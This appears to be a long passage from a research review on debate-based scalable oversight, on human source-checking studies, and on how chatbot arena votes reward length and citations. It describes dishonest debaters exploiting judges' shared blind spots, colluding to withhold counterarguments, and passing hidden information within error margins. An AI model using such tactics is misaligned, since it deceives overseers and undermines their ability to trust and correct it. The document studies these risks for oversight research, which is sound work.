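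Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can also influence the judge in other ways. Holland and colleagues study a protocol in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a computation, and the judge overrules her only if a disputed figure is off by more than a set margin. She can therefore alter every figure slightly within that margin to pass on information the judge never asked for. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while she still wins honestly. Similarly, a debater who argues correctly against boiling might choose true facts that favour a certain brand of bottled water. Holland and colleagues propose testing for persistent discrepancies across several rounds, which limits this influence but gives the judge's side more work.

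### Judges who err in the same direction

Irving and colleagues anticipated in 2018 that a judge might hold on to a false belief. People show belief bias, a tendency to assess an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If one debater, Alice, opens with a falsehood the judge believes, her opponent Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

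Their experiment with digits shows how opponents find such a weakness. When the machine judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly, so its error rate there did not indicate which lies would succeed in debate. In debate, successful lies were concentrated on eights and nines, and it was particularly easy to pass off a five as an eight or a four as a nine. This is probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the gap that distinguishes a five from an eight.

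Recursive debate adds to the danger because the debaters choose which question the judge finally decides. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 theoretical work as showing that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk.

Irving's essay *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule that would make debate tolerate some of these errors. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with anything he likes. Alice can then win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers he replaces. A case against boiling would fail if it depended entirely on how the judge reads one web page, but it might survive if it also used the salt pan and a health authority's advice, because Bob would have to replace several unrelated answers. Irving shows this for debaters with unlimited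 computing power and is unsure how much of it holds for realistic ones.

The rule also needs a value for ε, and Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, asked how anyone could measure it when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and time could supply better answers. Otherwise, he said, developers might raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, which he called not amazing. That procedure would set ε near the highest value at which the system still makes progress, which may differ from how often judges are wrong. Dai also suspected that all the answers bearing on one question might be such a tiny share of the total that Bob could replace every one. If ε is measured over everything people ask, the answers about one family's well could easily be that small a share.

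Juries are a simpler remedy, and Irving and colleagues had already suggested a majority vote among randomly chosen judges. According to *when consensus acquits*, the standard theory of juries, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785, assumes that jurors' impressions are independent given the truth. Suppose each juror misjudges 5% of possible final questions, and their errors are independent. The majority of a three-person jury then misjudges only 0.7%. But a dishonest debater needs only one question that the jury will misjudge. If it can steer the debate to any of 200 questions, it will almost certainly find one that fools a single judge. It has a 77% chance of finding one that fools most of a three-person jury, and about a 0.1% chance with a jury of eleven.

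Those figures no longer hold if the jurors share even a small blind spot. If 1% of questions fool every juror, the debater succeeds at least 87% of the time against a jury of any size. Adding raters who all trust a page with a famous name at the top would not help. The jury has to include people who are wrong about different things, for example some who check who published a page and others who know chemistry. Carro and colleagues say researchers have done little to test such juries.

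### Four checks and one blind spot

The same problem affects a single judge who checks several things. Zhang and colleagues analyse a person who questions one AI system, with no opponent, and accepts its claim after enough checks have passed. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and c the smallest chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

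1 − c(1 − q)

since a correct check catches it with a probability of at least 1 − q, and the worst case is that a bungled check always passes. With q = 0.2 and c = 0.875, the result is 0.3. If four such checks are independent, a false claim passes them all with a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

The proof requires the 30% limit to hold at every check, whatever happened at the earlier ones, but it does not require independence. A shared blind spot breaks this condition. Suppose the well-water rater accepts any page from a reputable body as support, and this habit lets 30% of false claims past the first check. If the other checks have the same weakness, those claims are certain to pass them too, and the overall figure stays at 30%. Adding one check that fails for unrelated reasons would cut it to 9%. Asking who published a page can therefore be worth doing even if it is no more reliable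 than thinking about the content, as long as different false claims get past it.

More checks also make true claims less likely to survive. With c = 0.875 and an AI system that always answers adequately, the formulas guarantee only a 59% chance that a true claim survives four checks.

Random selection is one way to keep the limit valid at every check. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once. An organiser who picks requirements at random, and checks each correctly nine times in ten, needs 332 checks to pass before the risk of accepting a faulty schedule falls below 5%. In a debate, Bob could point straight to the speaker with two sessions, which would save nearly all of that checking if the organiser agrees that the sessions clash. Zhang and colleagues add that checking a retrieved source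 does not establish that the source is correct, and that nobody has tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably.

### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues combine these pieces in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Here the system would do research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The developer would have to show that training had brought the debaters close to their best play, that the system then gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time, that continued training keeps this error rate low, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

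The first of these fails if both debaters avoid a good counterargument because they do not want humans to know about it. Training would then never reward that counterargument, and the judge would see a debate in which nobody exposed a lie. Buhl and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to rule this out. Showing that the system is rarely wrong also depends on good human input. They address this partly by excluding questions that involve value judgements and keeping to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias. They do not think a strong argument for safety is possible yet.

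*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three authors with the sketch, gives a less hopeful account of a large part of that subject. It argues that research on making AI systems safe contains many tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A post with the same title says that debate may not work for these tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. For example, five reports might all rely on one laboratory's measurement. Each can survive a debate on its own, and a judge who doesn't ask where the figure came from will count it five times.

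## Studies of how people check sources

If five sources repeat one laboratory's measurement, a judge has to ask where the figure came from to avoid counting it five times. Education researchers have tested for about two decades whether people ask this kind of question about what they read online. They have mostly studied students reading websites, so their results are only indirect evidence about people paid to rate AI output.

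### Students who don't look

The Stanford History Education Group's *Evaluating Information* (2016) analysed 7,804 responses from students in 12 states, from middle school to university. The group tests a skill it calls civic online reasoning. According to American Educator's *The Challenge That's Bigger Than Fake News* (2017), this skill includes identifying who is behind information and evaluating the evidence.

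In one task, 170 high-school students saw a photograph of misshapen daisies from an image-sharing site, with a caption about "nuclear birth defects" from the Fukushima disaster. Nearly 40% said the post was strong evidence about conditions near the power plant. Fewer than 20% questioned who had posted the picture or where it was taken. Another quarter rejected the post, but only because it didn't show other plants or animals, so they still took the photograph to be genuine. Training labels would have recorded only the students' verdicts, so this last group would have counted as good judges.

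The website minimumwage.com is a front for a Washington lobbyist, though it describes itself as the project of a nonpartisan research institute. Searching for the institute's name plus the word "funding" brings up several exposés. Among high-school students on an advanced history course, 9% worked out that the site was a front, compared with 7% of university students. Most of the university students never left the site.

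In the largest study, *Students' civic online reasoning*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave 3,446 high-school students six tasks and a live internet connection between June 2018 and May 2019. They report that the sample matched the country's high-school population. Ninety per cent of the students got no credit on four of the six tasks. Two-thirds could not tell news stories from advertisements on a magazine's home page. According to the News Literacy Project's *Study: Students show 'troubling' lack of news literacy skills*, students did worst at judging a climate website run by a group with fossil-fuel funding, with fewer than 2% of responses earning the top rating. In another task, students had to decide whether a Wikipedia entry or a page reproducing a gun lobby's brochure was the better place to start research on gun control.

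The students also saw an anonymous Facebook post that showed ballot-box stuffing and presented it as fraud in the 2016 Democratic primaries. The footage came from Russia. Fifty-two per cent of students called the post strong evidence of fraud in the United States, and only three students traced the footage. Nearly half did not call it strong evidence, and almost all of them made that judgment without finding out where the footage came from.

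The researchers chose these materials because they mislead, so the results don't measure how often people make mistakes in everyday reading. But misleading cases may be the ones that matter when training an AI system, since training can push a model towards whatever its judges get wrong.

Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010) watched 102 first-year students at a university in Chicago look up a dozen everyday things, such as where to get emergency contraception and the route of Darwin's voyage. The students had no time limit and did not know the study was about credibility. More than a quarter said they had picked a site because it came first in the search results. Only 10% remarked on a site's author or the author's credentials, and none of them verified either, even when they said aloud that they ought to. But 48% compared one site with another at least once, so many students looked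 for corroboration without paying attention to authorship.

Hargittai and colleagues also found that students' survey answers about how often they sought out other sources were unrelated to what they did when observed, which is a reason to be careful with more recent surveys. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, though they reported less growth in their ability to judge its accuracy. One student in *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) was open to all of a chatbot's suggestions and intended to fact-check them afterwards.

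### Fact checkers, historians and undergraduates

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, compared 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students. Participants thought aloud while they judged live websites and could leave a site or run a search whenever they liked.

One task used two articles about school bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact checker judged the Academy's site more reliable, while five of the historians gave no clear answer. Fifteen students chose the College and five chose the Academy.

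Of the students who took a side, three in four took the wrong one. This is a systematic error, the kind that extra votes make worse. The study had a small sample and used only one pair of websites, but it shows that able readers can share an error about sources rather than just make scattered mistakes.

The fact checkers used lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out from other sources who is behind it before judging what it says. They left the College's page after 32 seconds on average, compared with 88 seconds for the historians, and nine students never left it. One fact checker looked at the page for eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name and read about the split on Wikipedia. When he came back to the article, he noticed a phrase saying that no group should be singled out, and realised that it was an objection to programmes protecting gay pupils. He said he would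 never have known that from the article alone.

Most of the historians read vertically, staying on the page and judging it by its features. Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references, and one said, "they're citing real journals so I trust them a little bit more". Four of the article's ten references led to an online dictionary, news blogs and an advocacy group. The students gave weight to the official-sounding name, the logo, the bullet points and the lack of advertising. These readers paid some attention to provenance, but they were too willing to accept a page's own account of it. The well-water rater who sees a link to the World Health Organization and checks no further makes the same mistake.

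Some of these habits come from teaching. Most of the 263 college students in *Civic Preparation for the Digital Age* used ineffective strategies, many of which matched advice on university websites. Younger pupils use even weaker signs, such as the copyright symbol that 12- and 13-year-olds looked for in an earlier study described in *Trust issues*.

Wineburg and McGrew's second task returned to minimumwage.com. All ten fact checkers traced it to the public relations firm behind it, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. After five minutes, 80% of the students had not tried to find out who ran the site. The researchers then told anyone who had not reached the research institute's website that somebody else was paying for minimumwage.com, and gave them three more minutes to find out who. Six historians and 40% of the students eventually identified the firm. Many participants had not thought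 to ask who was behind the site, which an instruction can fix, but others asked and could not find the answer. One historian typed the site's name as two separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate.

The third task was to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine pupils suing California over teacher tenure. The students were the fastest to name the backer, Silicon Valley entrepreneur David Welch, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds against 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact checkers. But they scored 2.3 out of 4, against 3.6, because the marking rewarded finding the name in an established news source and confirming it elsewhere. One student took it from a teachers' union campaign site without comment. If only the answer counted, that student did as well as a fact checker who took 16 seconds longer.

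Most literacy studies score people on how well they investigate a source, so a low score does not imply an equally high rate of wrong verdicts. It does suggest that correct verdicts often rest on reasoning that would fail if someone set out to deceive the reader.

### Seeing the source without using it

Other readers see the source but give it no weight. In the 2016 Stanford tests, more than 80% of 203 middle-school students took an advertisement labelled "sponsored content" for a news story, and some of them mentioned the label in their answers. *Stanford researchers find students have trouble judging the credibility of information online* (Donald, 2016) describes a task with two Facebook posts, one from Fox News's verified account and one from an imitation. Over 30% of high-school students argued that the imitation was more trustworthy, citing its graphics.

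Readers can also find the right fact and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Measuring what matters* examined 109 responses from one biology teacher's pupils about a climate website that receives oil-industry money. Only 7% showed any attempt to research the site elsewhere before lessons, compared with 61% afterward. But some pupils who found the funding argued that money from a company as large as Exxon Mobil made the site more credible.

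Published accounts of the national study blur this distinction. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) say in *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* that 96% of students never learned of the climate site's ties to the fossil-fuel industry. According to the 2019 report, 96% failed to consider why those ties might make the site less credible. A student who learned of the ties but didn't think they mattered fits only the second description. The two failings need different remedies, since a prompt to look up the source won't help a reader who misunderstands what they find.

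Experimenters can measure how much weight people give a source by showing everyone the same text and changing only the name attached to it. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss did this at Yale in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). Students read articles on four topics, including whether the United States could build an atomic submarine. Some read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's position when it came from a trusted source, and about 7% when it came from a distrusted one. Both groups remembered the facts equally well. The students had therefore noticed the source and used it, without any training.

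Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Agreement had fallen among students who read the trusted version and risen among those who read the distrusted one. Psychologists call the delayed rise the sleeper effect, and the usual explanation is that people remember a message for longer than they remember its source. Herbert Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. A meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) found the effect mainly under certain conditions, such as when people learn the source after reading the message. Raters decide within minutes, so forgetting the source should matter little for a single verdict. It could matter for someone who reads hundreds of drafts and later remembers a claim from one of them as common knowledge, though none of these experiments tested that.

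Newer experiments find smaller effects. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Nicholas Dias, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) ran survey experiments with nearly 7,000 Americans. Making the publisher more prominent next to a headline did not noticeably improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Readers may still have considered the publisher, but distrusted outlets mostly ran headlines that already looked implausible, so the name added little information. The name changed readers' ratings when a headline's plausibility conflicted with their trust in the publisher, which could also lower belief in a true headline from a distrusted outlet.

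Labelling a text as AI-generated has mixed effects on readers. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by an AI model. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although about 95% of those who saw a label believed it. By contrast, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines as less accurate when they carried an AI label. Ratings fell for true and false headlines alike, so the label didn't help readers tell them apart.

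### Adults and chatbot answers

There is less evidence on adults. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* summarises a 2022 study by Ryan Moore and Jeffrey Hancock of 381 Americans aged 60 and over. Before training, those who later took a course researched headlines only 4% of the time, yet they correctly judged whether headlines were true 64% of the time. Judging almost entirely by content was therefore better than guessing, but it still led to many errors. Adults also differ in how much they check information. In *Digital divide in information verification among young seniors*, education was the main correlate, ahead of income.

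People adapt their source-checking habits when they use a chatbot. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, watched 30 adults aged 18 to 39 work through science-related dilemmas with Google and with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which cited its sources. They collected the data in 2023, so the chatbot is old. Participants often checked whether Bing Chat had summarised a cited page accurately, but not whether other sources agreed. They also relied on recognising the names of the sources it listed. Many assumed that a machine would be right, and nobody used the conversation to test the chatbot's credibility.

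In the well-water case, the first habit would catch the irrelevant World Health Organization page but not the kettle company's page, which the polished answer summarised faithfully. The second habit would catch neither page. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier work which found that showing sources beside an AI answer made people more confident.

In records of real conversations, chatbot answers seldom include a link the user could open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, mostly from collections of shared chats from 2025 or earlier. In about 369,000 pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Nearly 32% of those answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address, though the released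 records may lack some links that users saw. The user asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases, and continued without doing either in the rest.

The 28.7% figure may overstate or understate how much people check. It includes messages like "Are you sure?", which only ask the system that made the claim. It also misses anyone who checked in another tab without saying so, because the records do not include clicks or outside searches. An AI model sorted the replies, and the one person who reviewed a sample of its labels agreed with about nine in ten of them. Even so, a figure above a quarter is hard to reconcile with the idea that people believe whatever a chatbot tells them.

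### The case that people are vigilant

Some cognitive scientists think people are rather hard to fool. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people must have evolved ways of filtering what they hear, because communication has survived. If listeners believed everything, speakers would benefit from deceiving them, and listeners would eventually do better to stop listening. Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance towards the source, which covers the speaker's competence and goodwill, from vigilance towards the content, which covers how well a claim fits with what the listener already believes. Neither has to be visible all the time, just as people walking down a crowded street notice when somebody is about to bump into them without studying every passer-by.

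Hugo Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) collects the evidence on how people check sources. By about the age of four, children prefer to learn new words from someone who has named familiar objects correctly rather than someone who has named them wrongly. Adults given another person's estimate usually move towards it less than they should. Political persuasion mostly fails. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on votes in American general elections. Mercier argues that people who are unsure tend to keep their existing beliefs, so their typical error is to reject good information.

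People also recognise good arguments that they could not have produced themselves. In a well-known logic puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to turn over only the cards that could break the rule, which are E and 7. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9% of people working alone solved a puzzle of this type, compared with 75% of groups. Once one member sees why the 7 matters, the others can follow the explanation without knowing anything about the person giving it. Following an explanation in this way is close to what a judge has to do in debate.

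On this view, students who took minimumwage.com at face value were saving effort on a question that did not matter to them. Hargittai and colleagues similarly concede that people may take more care when searching about their own health than about a celebrity. If vigilance depends on stakes, classroom exercises underestimate how carefully people check sources when they have something to lose.

The defence is less reassuring when applied to raters. A rater judging a claim about well water will not be giving that water to a baby, and the theory predicts that people with little at stake will check little unless the job rewards checking. The evolutionary argument also concerns human speakers, who can lose their reputation when caught lying, so it gives no reason to expect people's filters to work on a system trained on many thousands of verdicts to produce whatever passes them. Mercier's evidence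 counts against general gullibility, but people may still have particular blind spots, and a few would be enough for training to produce false claims that raters accept.

### When ignoring the source is correct

Wineburg and McGrew mention a 2011 study of how academics read, in which mathematicians deliberately ignored a paper's author because the name "would only be a distraction". Historians in the same study wanted to know who the author was and what he or she represented. Both groups had good reason, since a mathematician can follow the proof but a historian cannot observe past events.

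Odds make the difference clear. If a reader's own assessment of a claim is independent of the source's reliability, then

odds after hearing the source = odds from the content × weight of the source

If a source is right nine times in ten, whether the claim is true or false, its endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9. Suppose a reader who knows no chemistry thinks there is a 20% chance that boiling removes nitrate, or odds of 1 to 4. The endorsement raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, so the reader now judges the claim true. A reader who remembers that salt stays in the pan when water boils away might start at 1%, and the same endorsement raises that only to about 8%. Looking up the source would take the second reader time without changing the verdict.

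A source that would make the claim whether or not it was true has a weight of 1. A reader who discovers that a kettle company wrote the page should therefore go back to the view of the claim they held before reading the page. A reader who takes the discovery as showing that the claim is false also gives the source the wrong weight.

### From web readers to paid raters

Unlike the students in these studies, paid raters are adults whom a company may have screened and instructed. Screening for education alone might not help much, since eight of Wineburg and McGrew's ten historians did not read the way fact checkers do. Instructions look more promising, given how many participants investigated minimumwage.com only after someone told them to. The fact checkers also show that people can check sources quickly when it is their profession and, as Wineburg and McGrew note, when they could lose their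 jobs over errors. Raters have a different incentive if their employer measures how often they agree with other raters.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than skill. The fact checkers needed almost three and a half minutes to find out who was behind one website. At that rate, a rater would spend about seven minutes on the two citations in the polished well-water answer before considering the claim itself. Experts can often rule a page out faster, but checking a dozen citations would probably still take longer than most rating jobs allow.

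Raters would also be judging model drafts rather than websites. Asking who is behind a website distinguishes the Academy from the College, but asking who wrote two drafts doesn't help when the same model wrote both. They would have to research the cited pages or search for the claim elsewhere. Lateral reading still works for that, but students' failure to look up a website's owner doesn't show how often raters would fail to look up a claim about nitrate.

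Like everyone in these studies, raters read vertically, because the answer is the first and often the only thing they see. A language model can easily produce the cues that persuaded historians and students, such as a list of references, neat headings and a scientific tone. This part of the literature applies best to raters, and it predicts that their errors will be in a consistent direction.

It also matters whether raters can search. *Measuring what matters* criticises tests that use screenshots or invented posts, because participants can judge only the content and cannot show whether they would have looked elsewhere. Many experiments on AI oversight deliberately impose the same restriction by giving the judge a fixed transcript and not allowing them to consult anything else. A fact checker then loses their main advantage over a student, and only the debaters can check sources.

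## What votes on deployed chatbots reveal

Visitors to public comparison sites read two AI answers and pick one, much as paid raters do. They have more freedom than the judges in most oversight experiments, because they ask their own questions and can open any web page an answer cites before they vote. Their votes show which features people tend to favor in an answer when they can check its sources but don't have to.

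### How a site separates style from the rest

On the best-known site, Chatbot Arena (now just Arena), a visitor types a prompt and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor picks one, declares a tie or says both are bad. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which scores each AI model based on which others it beats.

A model could earn a high score by writing good answers or by writing long ones. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the research group that then ran the site tried to tell these apart. It added a term for style to the formula:

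P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' scores, z measures the difference in length between their answers, and γ is a weight that the regression estimates along with the scores. To get z, LMSYS divides the difference by the answers' combined length and normalises the result. Twenty extra tokens therefore affect z much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

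The regression can estimate γ because each model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's, γ comes out positive. Headers, bold text and lists have their own weights, none above 0.031, compared with 0.249 for length. In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit advantage in length would give a model a 56% chance of winning.

That is a small effect on any single vote, but it changed some models' rankings a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini shared sixth place on the raw votes. Once LMSYS held style constant, they ranked 4th, 11th and 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and the model in first place stayed there.

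In 2025 Arena added emoji and tone to the list of cues, using an AI model to classify the tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. When a visitor asked for that tone, subtracting its effect removes part of what made the answer good.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar system inside a chat application, where nearly nine in ten users had a college degree. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even with length held constant. Scale AI suggests that people take the wait as a sign of deeper thinking. If so, they were judging partly by provenance, here the process that produced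 the text, and loading time is a poor clue to that process. Slower answers may also have been better in ways the regression did not control for.

The same doubt applies to length. LMSYS points out that an answer that shows its reasoning is longer and may well be better, so subtracting the whole effect of length can penalise good answers, as it can with reward models. The right correction also varies by task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site went back to uncorrected scores for search-enabled models in August 2025, after noticing that style affects those votes differently. In May 2026 it began correcting votes from one part of the site for a tendency to favour the answer on the left. Position is an easier cue to interpret because it has no bearing on an answer's quality.

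### Votes on answers with citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied votes on models that search the web and link to what they find. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the prompts asked for a specific fact, and the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or instructions.

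Using the same kind of regression, they found that people tended to prefer longer answers (weight 0.334) and answers that cited more sources (weight 0.209). For questions about a specific fact, the weight on length fell to 0.156.

Counting sources doesn't show whether they support the answer, so Miroyan and colleagues used an AI model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. The model split each answer into claims, read the page cited for each claim, and decided whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. When the researchers added the three counts to the regression, supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

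If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with an extra unit of supporting citations has a 57.2% chance of winning. An extra unit of irrelevant citations gives a 56.7% chance, so a model would gain half a percentage point by linking to the right page instead of one on a related topic. In the well-water example, the World Health Organization page about germs is an irrelevant citation. The kettle company's page would count as supporting, because the method ignores who wrote a page.

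Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. The real difference may be somewhat larger than they measured. Each citation the AI model put in the wrong group made the two groups look more alike. The irrelevant group also included pages on related subjects and claims that went slightly beyond their source, which a careful reader might forgive. And an answer with many cited claims, relevant or not, may contain more useful material.

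The result for contradictions is the least certain, because 800 conversations may have contained too few of them to reveal a modest penalty. But a voter who opened a link and found that the page contradicted the answer would presumably turn sharply against that answer. If voters often opened links, the penalty should have been large enough to detect even in a small sample.

Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, with a weight of −0.071. This seems at odds with the professional fact checker's use of Wikipedia to find out who ran a website. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers, they found Wikipedia pages that were too broad for the question or out of date for topics such as sports news. Voters may have been reacting to stale information without considering the source's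 name.

### When researchers do the judging

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) seems to contradict Search Arena. It analyses two collections of judgments on AI answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 by annotators with doctoral-level training. Both groups had access to the cited sources.

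Hou and colleagues measured the number of citations in an answer separately from their diversity, which is high when citations are spread evenly over many sources and zero when they all go to one. In SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity went with a 1.8-percentage-point higher chance of winning, while the same increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance. In ResearchQA, the chance was 11.7 points higher for diversity and 6.5 points lower for number.

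The ResearchQA answers used numbered citations and a reference list. In some answers, a number in the text had no entry in the list, or the list included a paper that the text never cited. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning.

Much of the apparent conflict over the number of citations arises because the studies counted different things. Search Arena counted the sources cited, which is closer to what Hou and colleagues call diversity. Their citation count, with diversity held constant, mostly measures repetition. An answer that cites five papers twice each is as diverse as one that cites them once each, but it has double the citations. Both groups of voters may like a wide range of sources, and the researchers among them may also dislike repeated citations.

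The two platforms also differed in how models got their sources. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same set of retrieved papers, so extra citations did not reflect a better search. In Search Arena, each model ran its own search, and models set to retrieve more material also cited more of it, so a long list of sources there may partly indicate a better-informed answer.

The voters also had different knowledge. A researcher who sees a familiar paper cited may remember its findings and notice if they have nothing to do with the claim. Someone asking a chatbot which laptop to buy usually can't do that with a list of web pages.

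The biggest difference may be in which faults readers can see. They can notice that a reference list has no entry 7 by scrolling down, but they have to open a cited page to learn that it is about germs. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their results do not show whether researchers would have caught the irrelevant citations that the public missed. Both sets of results are consistent with people penalising faults they can see in the answer and missing those they would have to open a link to find.

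Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs to four AI judges, which could not open the sources. None of the four significantly penalised mismatches. The researchers then deliberately damaged the reference lists. Changing publication years or scrambling the words in titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that links led to the wrong papers, reduced that likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. Because the researchers changed only the references, this test shows that the damage caused the judges to change their verdicts, whereas the analysis of human votes cannot show cause.

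### How much trust a citation adds

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran an experiment of this kind with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Some people's citations came from a web search on the answer, while others got links from other participants' questions.

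Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the first citation accounted for most of the gain. Citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address. They did this for 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and for the rest they saw only the numbers.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their regression, citations added 0.394 points and making them random subtracted 0.268, so random citations scored only about 0.13 points above none. With standard errors of about 0.09 on each figure, a gap that small could easily be chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes every effect look more certain than it is.

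Participants also seem unlikely to have detected most of the random citations, since anyone who did not use the mouse saw the same bracketed number either way. Some of the penalty for random links probably comes from differences between the people in the two groups. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to the presence of a citation than that they respond to its quality.

People gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Participants chose when to check, and Ding and colleagues think that doubts about an answer led people to check it. The lower ratings therefore don't necessarily show that checking exposes bad answers. Participants who found a random link did not trust later answers significantly less.

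Trusting an answer more because it cites sources is reasonable if citations are usually sound. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested how often they are. They put 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to ten search-enabled models from five companies. The questions covered subjects including medicine, law and personal finance. The researchers then retrieved the cited pages and had an AI judge score 761,495 citations. They had tested the judge's reliability against human annotators.

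In 30.6% of cases, the answer did not faithfully reflect the page it cited. The rate ranged from 12.3% for the best model to 44.9% for the worst. The claim could still be true, just as a statement about nitrate can be correct even if it links to a page about germs. Separately, 27.1% of citations were to a kind of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. For most models, this rate was nearly twice as high on subjects that affect people's health or money as on others.

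The models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. OpenAI's GPT-5 seldom chose unsuitable sources (8.0%) but misreported the content of its sources 42.3% of the time. A Claude Haiku model misreported only 12.3% but chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time. Both models have successors, which may do better.

Seo and colleagues found that the failures they measured occurred independently of one another. If so, only about half of all citations were both faithful and from a suitable kind of source.

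People seem to want citations where mistakes can do harm. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more, and medical claims ranked above every other category. But a voter may value a citation as a sign that the claim could be checked, and leave the checking to somebody else.

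### What a vote leaves out

A vote for the polished well-water answer would not prove that the voter believed it. The voter might like the fuller explanation and intend to confirm it before making up the bottle. Miroyan and colleagues treat a vote as a sign of which answer suited that person, without assuming that the answer was correct. They had three experts judge 100 of the pairs, and the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since only the user knows what they wanted from the question.

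These studies rarely establish which answer was right, so they don't show how often a cue led someone to choose a false claim over a true one. A cue with a weight of around 0.3 mostly decides contests that were already close.

The regressions also cannot show that citations caused voters to prefer an answer. Voters may have preferred answers with more sources only because those answers were better researched. In that case the voters would not be biased, but a reward model fitted to their votes could still learn to reward citations, and training could then produce more citations without the research that used to come with them. Hou and colleagues make a similar point about AI judges, which can learn to rely on a feature whether or not it caused the human preference.

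### Votes as a training signal

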